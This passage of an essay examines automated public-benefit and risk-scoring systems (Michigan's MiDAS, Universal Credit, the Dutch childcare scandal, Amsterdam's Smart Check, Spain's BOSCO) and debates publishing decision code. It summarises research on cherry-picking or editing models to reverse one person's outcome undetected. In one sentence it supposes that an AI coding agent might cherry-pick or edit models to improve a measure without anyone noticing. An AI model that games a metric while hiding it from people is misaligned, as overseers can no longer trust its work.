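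2. When it found a difference, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer.
3. If the claimant did not answer, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, it recorded fraud.
4. It ended the person's right to benefits and added penalties.

The first step repeats Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $7,800 over 13 weeks gives $600 a week, so those seven reports look false.

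The third step was worse. MiDAS searched back over six years, and people who had long since found work had no reason to check their old accounts. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. Nobody at the agency took part in the process, and until August 2015 the agency made no attempt to find out whether a false statement was deliberate or accidental, even though fraud generally requires intent.

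The agency accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, and some faced penalties of over $187,000. The penalties it collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. A later review of over 22,000 of the fraud findings showed that 93% were wrong.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, the press and a class action. Two years later, the state passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings, refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The lawsuits took much longer:

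| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *Zynda* | In 2017 the state agreed to have a person review every allegation of fraud |
| *Bauserman* | A $20 million settlement in 2024 for people wrongly accused |
| *Cahoo* | Two contractors paid $120,000 and $60,000 in 2024; the courts had dismissed the claims against state officials |
| *Saunders* | A $55 million settlement, awaiting final approval in April 2025, for people who had to repay before their appeals were resolved |

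If the code had been published, anyone reading it would have seen that the third step counted silence as fraud. Lawyers instead had to work this out from their clients' accounts. The state could not have argued convincingly that publishing this step would help cheats, because a person who learns that silence counts as fraud can only respond by logging in and answering.

On the other hand, the lawyers soon had evidence. Legal aid offices received a flood of calls shortly after the launch, and the judges who heard appeals were openly scathing. Gilman argues that by 2014 the agency had seen more than enough cases to recognise the problem but refused to change course. The code would also not have shown that the agency had corrupted records when it moved them from the old system, or that letters had gone to the wrong address. Publishing the code would have been most valuable before October 2013,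 because an outside reviewer could then have objected to the third step before it harmed anyone.

### Two paydays in one month

Britain's Universal Credit payments depend on what a claimant earns in a fixed monthly assessment period. Suppose a mother's period runs from the 28th of each month to the 27th of the next, and her employer pays her £1,200 on the 28th. When the 28th falls on a Saturday, the employer pays her on Friday the 27th. The period ending that day contains two salaries, and the next one may contain none.

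Her total pay has not changed, but the two errors don't cancel out if the benefit ignores part of each month's earnings. Suppose it ignores the first £300 and then falls by 50p for each further pound (the real amounts are different). Her earnings ordinarily reduce the benefit by £450 a month, or £900 over two months. When both salary payments fall in one period, the reduction is £1,050 in that period and nothing in the next. She permanently loses £150 and has to get through a month with a much smaller benefit.

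Four single working mothers challenged the department over this. Privacy International reports that in 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously found the department's failure to correct the problem irrational and therefore unlawful. The department had known about the problem but said that correcting it would require a new calculation system costing at least £7.5 million, and thousands of manual calculations. As many as 85,000 people may have been affected, which puts that minimum cost at about £88 each. The judges saw no reason why programmers could not make the system recognise two roughly equal payments as salaries for different months. The department did not appeal.

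Critics could find this error without the code. A claimant could see the dates of her assessment period, the dates on her payslips and the drop in her benefit. The department could see them too, and chose not to change the program.

Still, published code could have helped in two ways. Before Universal Credit began in 2013, anyone who ran a payroll could have read a public list of test cases and noticed that none included an early payday. A correction would presumably have been cheaper then. Later, when the department told the court that a correction was impractical, independent programmers could have examined the code and estimated the work themselves. When a government keeps its code secret, usually only the government can say how hard it would be to change, and judges may not always be as sceptical as these were.

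### Every deposit counts as income

In May 2020 South Africa introduced a monthly Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income. It is now worth R370, and about 8 million people receive it. Applicants must have an income of no more than R624 a month. The social security agency checks this automatically, using government databases and deposits into each applicant's bank account.

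The bank check only adds up the month's deposits and compares the total with R624, though Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) treats the resulting court case as a warning about AI. If a woman with no income lets her brother receive R700 in wages through her account, the program counts the R700 as her income and refuses the grant. It would do the same with a loan.

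In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support" means support the person has a right to, which excludes occasional help. The judge found the bank check unfair and unreasonable, and concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and the cost. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stayed on them long after their circumstances had changed. The regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

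The applicants cited 2021 research suggesting that the databases led to a false rejection rate of 35%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by the time the case reached that court, the applicants put the error rate at 33% and said that 99% of people who appealed against a refusal lost. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, but a high rate of failed appeals gives little assurance that the refusals were correct when applicants cannot submit a missing document.

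That court heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), the government argued that a system with 15 million people on it would face "administrative paralysis" if staff had to step in, and that the applicants' proposed changes could cost up to R139 billion a year. Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that a government that cannot afford to pay everyone should limit the numbers openly by changing the eligibility criteria. The judges had not ruled by 25 November, and the government was delaying a permanent income support policy until they did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

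Brickhill's argument resembles the case for the code requirement. If ministers had been required to publish a rule refusing anyone whose account received more than R624 for any reason, they would have had to defend that wording. The regulations mentioned bank checks but did not define "income", so the agency could adopt a harsh reading of the term without announcing it.

However, the reading was fairly easy to discover. The application form asked how much money a person had received in the last month, "including gifts", and campaigners had gathered statements from people whom the checks had excluded. But the campaigners lacked reliable figures on how many eligible people the agency was turning away. The agency could produce those figures by checking a random sample of refusals by hand, which would probably do more to settle the dispute than its source code would.

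### The Dutch repayment rule and risk model

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved both a harsh repayment rule and a model that selected families for investigation. Accounts often conflate the two, but a code requirement would have affected them differently.

The Dutch state pays up to 90% of a low-income family's childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. In code, the rule is short:

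```python
if parent_share_proved < parent_share_due:
    allowance = 0
```

If a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the state paid €9,000, a parent who could prove paying only €900 of the remaining €1,000 had to repay the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted for years that the law required this. In October 2019 it reversed its position and allowed the authority to reduce the allowance in proportion instead.

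From 2013 the authority used the risk model to pick out claims that might be fraudulent. The model associated low income and ethnic minority background with fraud, and dual nationality was one of its data points. People of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely to come under suspicion, according to research that Gilman cites.

Correcting only the biased model or only the all-or-nothing rule would have left serious harm. If the authority had chosen families by lottery, those who failed the check would still have lost their whole allowance. If it had kept the model but reduced allowances in proportion, it would still have investigated immigrants too often, but a missing €100 would not have ruined them. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents, and more than 1,600 children went into foster care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

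Published code would have revealed little about the repayment rule, because parents learned of it from the demands they received and judges had read and upheld it. A published test case would have been most likely to help. A member of parliament who saw that a shortfall of €100 produced a debt of €9,000 might have asked whether anyone intended that result, without having to understand the case law. But the harshness was not entirely an oversight. A parliamentary inquiry criticised officials for assuming that 80% of recipients were fraudsters, and people who believed that might have defended the result.

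Disclosure would have been much more useful for the model. Parents could not find out why the authority suspected them, and officials hid how the system worked and misled parliament about it. A list of the model's inputs would have shown that it used nationality, and a lawyer could have objected to that without knowing any statistics. Proving the harm would also have required figures on whom the model selected. Removing nationality would not have been enough to make the selection fair, because the model also counted low income against a family and could have kept selecting many of the same people.

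## Choosing among rules when the decision rests on a prediction

Dutch law sets out who may receive childcare benefit, but no statute lists the signs of a fraudulent claim, so the tax authority used a risk model to guess. Lenders, employers and judges are often in a similar position when they predict whether someone will repay a loan, do well in a job or get arrested again. Because there is no legal text to encode, the argument is about which rule to use. A regulator who insists on a readable rule needs to know how much accuracy is lost by requiring one, and who chooses among the many rules that predict about equally well.

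### How a computer learns a short rule

A program called CORELS, which Rudin described in 2018, learns a list of if-then rules from past cases. It looks for the list with the lowest total of:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The person running the program chooses λ, which is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 10 mistakes in every 1,000 cases to earn its place. Trying every possible list could take until the end of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical theorems to rule out huge numbers of them at once. For data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute:

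```python
if 18 <= age <= 20 and sex == "male":
    predict_arrest = True        # within two years
elif 21 <= age <= 23 and 2 <= prior_offences <= 3:
    predict_arrest = True
elif prior_offences > 3:
    predict_arrest = True
else:
    predict_arrest = False
```

Nobody wrote these conditions by hand, but anyone can follow them and object to them. The list predicts that a 19-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested, but that a woman of the same age and record will not. It also stops predicting arrest for someone with two earlier offences on the day they turn 24. The program has no bug, so a critic of either result is alleging a rule-choice error.

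A related program, RiskSLIM, learns scoring tables like the ones doctors use. It searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit past outcomes, with a penalty of λ for each fact that earns or loses points. One of its tables estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. The table adds one point each for two or more prior arrests, five or more prior arrests, a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older. A total of s points means a risk of 1/(1 + e<sup>1−s</sup>). A 22-year-old with six prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 3, a risk of 88%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1, a risk of 50%.

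Doctors have designed hundreds of such tables themselves, but designing a good one is hard. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding and removing facts by hand before RiskSLIM helped.

### What a readable rule costs in accuracy

Rudin used the CORELS list to challenge COMPAS, the commercial score that US courts use. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and the CORELS list uses only three, but their predictions were similarly accurate in Broward County.

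This was good evidence that courts did not need COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general. CORELS learned its rules from Broward County data, while experts had designed COMPAS from surveys, so CORELS may have had a local advantage. COMPAS was also not built with machine learning, so beating it does not show that a short list of rules can match the best opaque models.

Newer comparisons include stronger competing models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested six models on 24 real datasets in areas such as credit, health and marketing. Its main measure of accuracy was AUC, which for loans is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5.

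| Model | Type | Average AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Opaque | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| XGBoost | Opaque | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| RuleFit | Interpretable, compact | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Interpretable, compact | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Interpretable, compact | 0.898 | 134 |

An explainable boosting machine gives each fact its own lookup table, with further tables for some pairs of facts, and adds up the entries. It was as accurate as the opaque models, but checking all of it would mean inspecting more than 2,000 entries. The compact models, two of which Krishnamoorthy designed, misordered about one more pair of cases in every hundred. None of them would fit on an index card, so the study doesn't test Rudin's claim about models that small.

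To apply Rudin's test of equal accuracy, a regulator would have to decide whether 0.900 is equal to 0.909. For bail or a benefit, that seems a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a rule people can check. The same loss might be too large for a medical test that millions of people take. The COMPAS data were among the hardest to predict in Krishnamoorthy's study, with AUCs no higher than about 0.8. Age and criminal record may not contain enough information to predict arrest well, however complicated the model.

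Averages also hide large differences between datasets. A short model can miss facts that matter only in combination, such as two blood tests that reveal a disease only when read together. Krishnamoorthy's models search for such pairs. On artificial data with two such pairs among 100 facts, IAIML-A scored 0.960 and XGBoost scored 0.881. But on another artificial dataset, IAIML-A scored only 0.710 and IAIML-R scored 0.997.

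A regulator can't safely prescribe one kind of readable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found no stable ranking. Measurable features of a dataset, such as its size, did not reliably predict which method would do best. An agency would therefore have to try several methods, and those that produce the sparsest models took longer to train.

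Opaque models are improving too. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews a newer kind, which developers train on very large datasets before applying it to a lender's records. Krishnamoorthy did not test one, so it is still unclear whether readable models can match them.

### Where the claim fails: images and text

All of these comparisons use data that would fit in a spreadsheet. A photograph is millions of numbers to a computer, and no short rule about individual pixels will recognise a tumour. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argued that readable models need not lose accuracy on images either. One example, which Rudin also describes, is a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head, chest and tail with parts of earlier photographs, and it was as accurate as the ordinary network it was adapted from.

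But this is a weaker sort of readability, and the network would not meet the code requirement. A person can see which parts the network compared but can't work out its similarity scores by hand, because it learned its measure of similarity too.

People need to understand what such models rely on. Rudin cites a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images instead of the patient's condition. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges concern that research on explaining deep networks has had little practical effect. Turning a network's internal signals into meaningful concepts remains a bottleneck. For example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, which a map of important pixels doesn't show. The paper also cites a benchmark of language models in which ordinary prompting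 and retraining often controlled behaviour better than methods based on the models' internal workings.

Banning opaque models could make decisions that depend on images or free text much less accurate. A compromise would be to let an opaque model extract facts from a document and have readable code decide the case, as in the Eligibility Module. Someone could at least check each extracted fact against the document.

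### A language model that writes the rules

The founder-screening system in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (March 2026) uses structured records of education, jobs and earlier companies instead of free text. Its data cover 4,500 founders, 9% of whom succeeded, meaning their company was sold, went public or raised more than $500 million. GPT-5.2 was given the records of 120 of these founders, half of them successful, and wrote 30 rules in Python. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and had already sold a company or taken one public.

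A program then ran every rule on all the founders and applied three checks:

- The founders who matched the rule had to succeed more often than average.
- The difference had to be large enough that it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.
- The rule had to match between 1% and 50% of founders.

Nineteen of the 30 rules passed the test for chance. A standard statistical method gave each accepted rule a weight, and the system added up the weights to score a founder. It then told GPT-5.2 which groups of founders the rules handled badly and asked for 30 more rules.

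After the second round, 37.5% of the founders the system picked had succeeded, and it found 16.3% of all successful founders. In a group of 4,500, that means picking about 176 founders, of whom 66 succeeded, and missing 339 others who also succeeded. Top venture capital firms had a success rate of 23% on the same benchmark.

The paper says the system outperformed GPT-4o, which judged founders directly, but it did so only on the share of picks that succeeded. On a combined score that also counts missed successes, the system got 25.0% in its second round, below GPT-4o's 25.7% and its own first-round 27.7%. The second-round figures are also odd, because 37.5% of picks succeeding and 16.3% of successes found would ordinarily give a combined score of about 30%. One of the figures may be wrong, unless they are averages over separate test groups.

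The checks also have problems. Four of the five second-round rules that the paper ranks highest match fewer than 1% of founders, which should have disqualified them. The top rule, about experience in cybersecurity, matches only about 17 people. The program also selected its rules using all 4,500 founders, then tested the system on some of the same founders, so the reported accuracy is probably too high. A fair test would use founders whose data had not been used to choose the rules.

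Still, anyone can find these weaknesses because the rules are readable. A critic could also object to the rule that favours graduates of the world's top ten universities, who were about twice as likely as average to succeed. Even if the rule is accurate, it may favour people whose parents could pay the fees.

### Many rules that predict equally well

GPT-5.2 could presumably have written 30 other rules that worked about as well, and some founders would have got a different answer from them. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two rules are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 people. If they are wrong about the same 100, they agree on everyone. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 200 people, because each rule is right wherever the other is wrong. If they share 60 mistakes, they disagree about 80 people. Each rule is 90% accurate in all three cases, so a developer can't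 choose between them on accuracy alone.

An honest developer can use this freedom to pick the model that treats groups most equally, without losing accuracy. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) examined what a dishonest developer could do in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, using public data on home-equity borrowers, defendants scored by COMPAS, applicants to a German bank, and incomes in the US census.

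In one approach, the developer trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that gives the desired answer about a particular person. The researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset, varying the type of model, the treatment of missing data and the random starting point. They kept those whose error was at most 1% worse than that of a model an honest analyst would have chosen. The table shows the share of people for whom at least one of these models reversed the decision:

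| Data | One measure of error | With four further checks |
|---|---|---|
| German bank applicants | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| COMPAS defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Home-equity borrowers | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Census incomes | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The further checks covered other aspects of accuracy and whether the model treated protected groups worse. Different people needed different models, so these percentages don't mean that one model could reverse half the German bank's decisions. The danger is to someone the developer has a reason to target, such as a borrower who is suing the bank.

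The other approach is to edit a finished model. Large models add up many small numbers for each person. With enough of these numbers, someone can alter them so that the changes add up for one person and cancel out for everyone else. Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for any of about 13,000 people except one while keeping the error within 1%. But some of the models they needed were enormous, including one with 24,000 decision trees for about 5,000 defendants. This method would not work on the CORELS list, where changing one person's result changes it for everyone in the same category.

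Readability gives less protection against the first approach. Chou and colleagues searched among opaque models, and very short lists may offer less choice. But a developer who can defend an age limit of either 23 or 24 can still decide what happens to someone aged 24.

Auditors would struggle to detect that a model had been edited or cherry-picked. If they can only read documents and query the model, they could detect neither. With access to the training data and code, they could detect editing, because rerunning the code would produce the original model. But rerunning it would not expose cherry-picking, since the result would be exactly the model the developer chose. To detect cherry-picking, auditors need to know the plan the developer made before starting to search for a model.

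The researchers used a language model to find 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, on uses such as credit, hiring and bail, and then read them closely. No area required developers to register a search plan in advance, although some scientists do so voluntarily. Publishing the final code, even with test cases, would not fill this gap.

For a single analysis, such as expert evidence in court, Chou and colleagues recommend registering the plan. That seems easy and sensible, but companies that constantly update their models would find it harder. The researchers ask these companies to keep dated versions so that a court could judge a disputed decision by the model in use at the time. An agency could also run several equally accurate models and send a case to an official when they disagree. An existing algorithm tries to reconcile such models automatically,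 but when the rival model was chosen to reverse a defendant's decision, the reversal remained after reconciliation for 31% of COMPAS defendants, compared with 7.5% when the rival was chosen at random.

All of this can happen without bad intent. A developer might ask an AI coding agent to improve some measure, and the agent could cherry-pick or edit models without anyone noticing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

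Amsterdam tried to choose its rule openly. In 2019, city officials who were well aware of the childcare benefit scandal began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, which included a person's assets and any earlier benefits but not sex, nationality or age. An application with a risk score above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

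The city consulted its privacy officials, the consultancy Deloitte and a council of benefit recipients and advocates. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), only the council opposed the project. It objected to variables such as year of birth, and the city removed them. One clear benefit of openness is that people with no technical training could see which variables the model used and get some of them removed.

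The bias was harder to see. Journalists asked for the code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, they describe what they found when they tested several versions:

| Who or what chose the applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
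| Original model | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) and men (by 14%) |
| Adjusted model, on earlier applications | Little difference by nationality, but still men |
| Adjusted model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The city adjusted the model by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the model's mistakes fell more evenly on people of different nationalities. This is the honest use of multiplicity, but the bias returned in the opposite direction, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish why. The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so chance may explain some of the reversal.

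The result also depended on how the city defined fairness. The original model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. The city compared 177 with 137 and concluded that non-Dutch applicants bore more of the mistakes. But among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, so by that measure it looks biased against the Dutch. When two groups differ in how many applications really need investigating, a model generally can't satisfy both definitions, so someone has to choose between them and can't settle that choice by examining the code.

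Correcting one bias also worsened another. Parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after the adjustment. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the project, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women.

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check also led to more investigations in the pilot, when it was supposed to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. One likely cause is that more than half of the past cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

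In November 2023, the alderman in charge stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness* lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's earlier claims that it was fairer and more accurate than staff.

Neither sex nor nationality was among the 15 inputs, so a reader of the inputs could not have predicted these results. The city and the journalists found the bias by counting mistakes in each group. This required personal data that privacy law kept the city from sharing, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the earlier results.

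Stopping the pilot did not end the bias either, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

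## What disclosure laws demand and what inspection has changed

Amsterdam handed over the code of Smart Check as soon as journalists asked. Less obliging agencies give outsiders only what the law requires, which in most places is a description of the decision rule. Supporters of the code requirement want outsiders to get the code too, because they assume that people who can read a faulty rule will get it corrected. Experience in Spain and France shows how far that assumption holds.

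### What the law demands now

A 2016 French law made the source code of public bodies' software a public document, which anyone may request unless an exception such as security applies. Public bodies with more than fifty staff must also publish the main rules of the algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. Someone who receives such a decision can ask how far the program contributed to it, which data it used and how much weight it gave each factor. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that an authority must be able to explain in detail how its algorithm treated a person. It also barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. An agency would struggle to explain an opaque learned model's decisions in that detail, though the Council did not require every rule to exist as readable code.

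EU data protection law also covers companies, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a program makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how personal data had led to the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A firm could instead say how different data would have changed the outcome. The woman with one month at 1,510, for example, might learn that 1,499 would have been accepted. If a firm says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see the information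 and weigh the firm's interest against the person's.

The court was right that a formula is a poor explanation for most customers. But a charity that wants to check the rule for thousands of people needs the formula, and it would not get it under this judgment.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide on public benefits or assess credit. Their makers must document them for regulators, who can demand the source code if other checks prove insufficient. People affected by the systems' decisions can ask for an explanation. These duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. They may not apply to many benefit systems, because the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

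Canada's directive on automated decision-making binds federal departments. The 2019 version required them to publish an impact assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and release custom source code that the government owns, with exceptions. The standard at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development covers explaining automated decisions and letting people challenge them, but not publishing code.

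| Duty | Strength for the public |
|---|---|
| France, public bodies | Describe the rule; disclose the code on request, with exceptions |
| EU data protection law | Describe the rule to the person affected |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Describe the rule to the person affected; only regulators can demand the code |
| Canada, federal departments | Describe the rule; disclose some government-owned code |
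| New Zealand, welfare ministry | Describe the rule |

None of these duties requires an agency to publish runnable code with test cases, or to use such code to produce every decision.

### A refusal without reasons

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. A customer applies to an electricity company, which enters the details into BOSCO, a program on the website of the ministry responsible for energy. According to *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo), BOSCO then checks the requirements automatically. It reports either whether the customer qualifies or that it could not carry out the check. The company has to follow the result.

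BOSCO does not give a reason when somebody fails to qualify. It makes some sense to keep this from the company, which has no need to know about a customer's disability or history of domestic violence. But the customer has no way to find out either. Anyone who disagrees can complain to a consumer service, but without knowing whether the program got their income, pension or family wrong.

Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million people received the discount, out of 5.5 million who might have qualified. The previous government had expected 2.5 million recipients. Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, blamed the complicated application process, faulty software and unexplained refusals. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so the shortfall does not show how many people lost the discount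 because of errors in BOSCO.

### Errors that Civio found without the code

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, the source code in use and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer. When Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, the ministry argued that source code was not public information and that disclosure would endanger national security.

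In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. Civio received a functional analysis, which set out what the program does and how, and a list of test cases, which described the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

Civio reported later that year that BOSCO was refusing people entitled to the discount. It told the courts that the program turned down widows who qualified and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

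Someone could find the error about large families, for example, without seeing any code. A ministerial order requires companies to put large families through the check only if the families claim to be "severely vulnerable", a separate category with its own requirements. If a functional analysis has the program demand consent from every large family, a reader with both documents can see that they conflict and why it matters, since a company cannot process an application if a required consent is missing.

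In December 2021, the first court to hear Civio's case ruled that the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, so Civio's claims about errors were unfounded. This reasoning is weak, because a ministry's description of its program cannot prove that the program matches the description. The court also said that an administrative body, not the software, made each decision. But no official took part in the check, and in 2024 Spain's data protection agency classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions.

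The National Court rejected Civio's appeal in April 2024 and ordered it to pay costs. Both courts gave great weight to a report by the ministry's head of information technology, who warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws. They might then read applicants' personal data, get into other databases, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

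The Supreme Court reversed both decisions on 11 September 2025. By then the transparency council had changed its mind about algorithms and withdrawn from the case, so only the government still opposed Civio.

The court accepted that BOSCO was a copyrighted program, and Civio conceded the point at the hearing. But Spanish law allows an authority to withhold information only if the refusal is proportionate, and the court found that the government had little to lose from disclosure. Copyright exists mainly so that creators can earn back what they invested, but the state had written BOSCO because electricity law required it to, and was not competing to sell it. A government that buys its software from a private vendor could argue more strongly for secrecy, and the judgment does not settle how courts should decide such cases.

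The court also suggested, but did not impose, ways to limit any damage. For example, the government could forbid Civio to share the code or use it for other purposes, or have it sign a confidentiality agreement. But if the government required confidentiality, Civio could audit the program while claimants and their lawyers would still have to rely on Civio's account of the code.

The judges could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carries some security risk, so they asked whether that risk justified a refusal. An expert report from the National Cryptologic Centre had said that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more serious. The court reasoned that if a risk common to all software were enough, nobody could obtain the code of any public program. It added that outside readers may find weaknesses that the ministry could then repair, and that Spain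 had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, although that also dealt with sensitive matters. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data. The government had itself described the program as merely an auxiliary tool, which made it harder to argue that disclosing the code would threaten public security.

The court then reasoned that BOSCO repeats any mistake for everyone in the same situation, whereas an official who misreads one form harms only one applicant. The judgment calls this a "multiplier effect". Unexplained refusals make it worse, because each person who receives one is unlikely to realise that others have had the same refusal. The judges also noted that Spain had no independent authority checking such programs. They concluded that the ministry's functional explanation was not enough, since only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the instructions followed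 the law.

Civio announced that the ruling now applies to every program that public administrations use and that affects citizens, which seems too broad. The court said that transparency about automated decisions "may sometimes require" access to source code, and it reached its conclusion by weighing the facts about BOSCO, which grants a social right, decides without an official, gives no reasons and belongs to the state. The source code of a program that differed on one or two of these points might well stay secret.

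Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, also reads it more narrowly. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, the judge says that access to source code is neither the only nor the best way to achieve transparency, because most citizens cannot understand code and a duty to publish it might keep good suppliers from selling to the government. Quintana Carretero would accept programs that explain their decisions and that independent experts can verify. An administration that offers neither risks a court order to release everything, including the code. On this reading, disclosure is mainly a penalty for having no better safeguard. This is reasonable for software a state has already bought, but it lets the agency choose the safeguard, and claimants would have to sue to find out whether it was good enough.

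### A judgment without delivery

At the end of 2025, more than seven years after requesting the code, Civio still did not have it, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio's archive of the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but no source code. Although this is the most important court victory in Europe for access to official code, as far as is publicly known, no one outside the government has yet read any of BOSCO's source code.

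Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had failed to obey and 942 that regional and local authorities had failed to obey. A right to request code will be of little use if an agency can ignore the order to provide it and the requester has to go back to court. A duty to publish code before the program makes its first decision would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could immediately see whether the agency had complied.

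Civio asked for the code in use in 2018. Ministries amend programs as the law changes, so a version that arrives years later may not be the one used to refuse a particular widow. To check an old refusal, a reader would need the version of the code and the rules that applied at the time.

### What different kinds of access can reveal

The BOSCO case shows that outsiders can find serious errors using a functional specification and a list of test cases. For some purposes these documents are better than code, because they state what the ministry was trying to do in ordinary language that a welfare adviser can read. But they have a limitation that careful reading cannot overcome.

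Suppose the law requires averaging the pay of the woman who earned 1,480, 1,510 and 1,490, and the specification says so, but a programmer writes code that checks each month separately. If every test case involves someone with steady pay, the specification and the test cases will both be correct, and an outsider who had only those documents would approve the faulty program. Such documents can reveal an error of the kind Civio reported, because it may appear in the ministry's own account of the program, but they would not show errors that programmers introduced afterwards.

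| What the outsider has | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | Instructions that contradict the law | Code that departs from the instructions |
| Test cases with expected results | A wrong expected result; a group that nobody tested | What the program really does in those cases |
| Source code | A condition that no document mentions | Bad data; a different version in use |
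| A program the outsider can run | Wrong answers in the cases tried | Wrong answers in cases nobody tries |

The transparency council had ordered the ministry to supply the results of its tests. According to the Tribunal Supremo, the ministry supplied a document that listed situations and how the program would respond. A record of BOSCO's actual responses to those situations would have been more useful, because it could have shown where the program differed from the plan. An agency could publish such a record without disclosing its code, and without most of the security risks the Spanish government raised.

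Reading source code cannot prove that a program is free of errors either. Most of the French law students who read a short piece of faulty code missed the reversed sign, and BOSCO is presumably much longer. Its answers also depend on government records that no outsider can see. But with the code, Civio could look for errors that the ministry did not know about and so could not have described.

### What followed when France published its code

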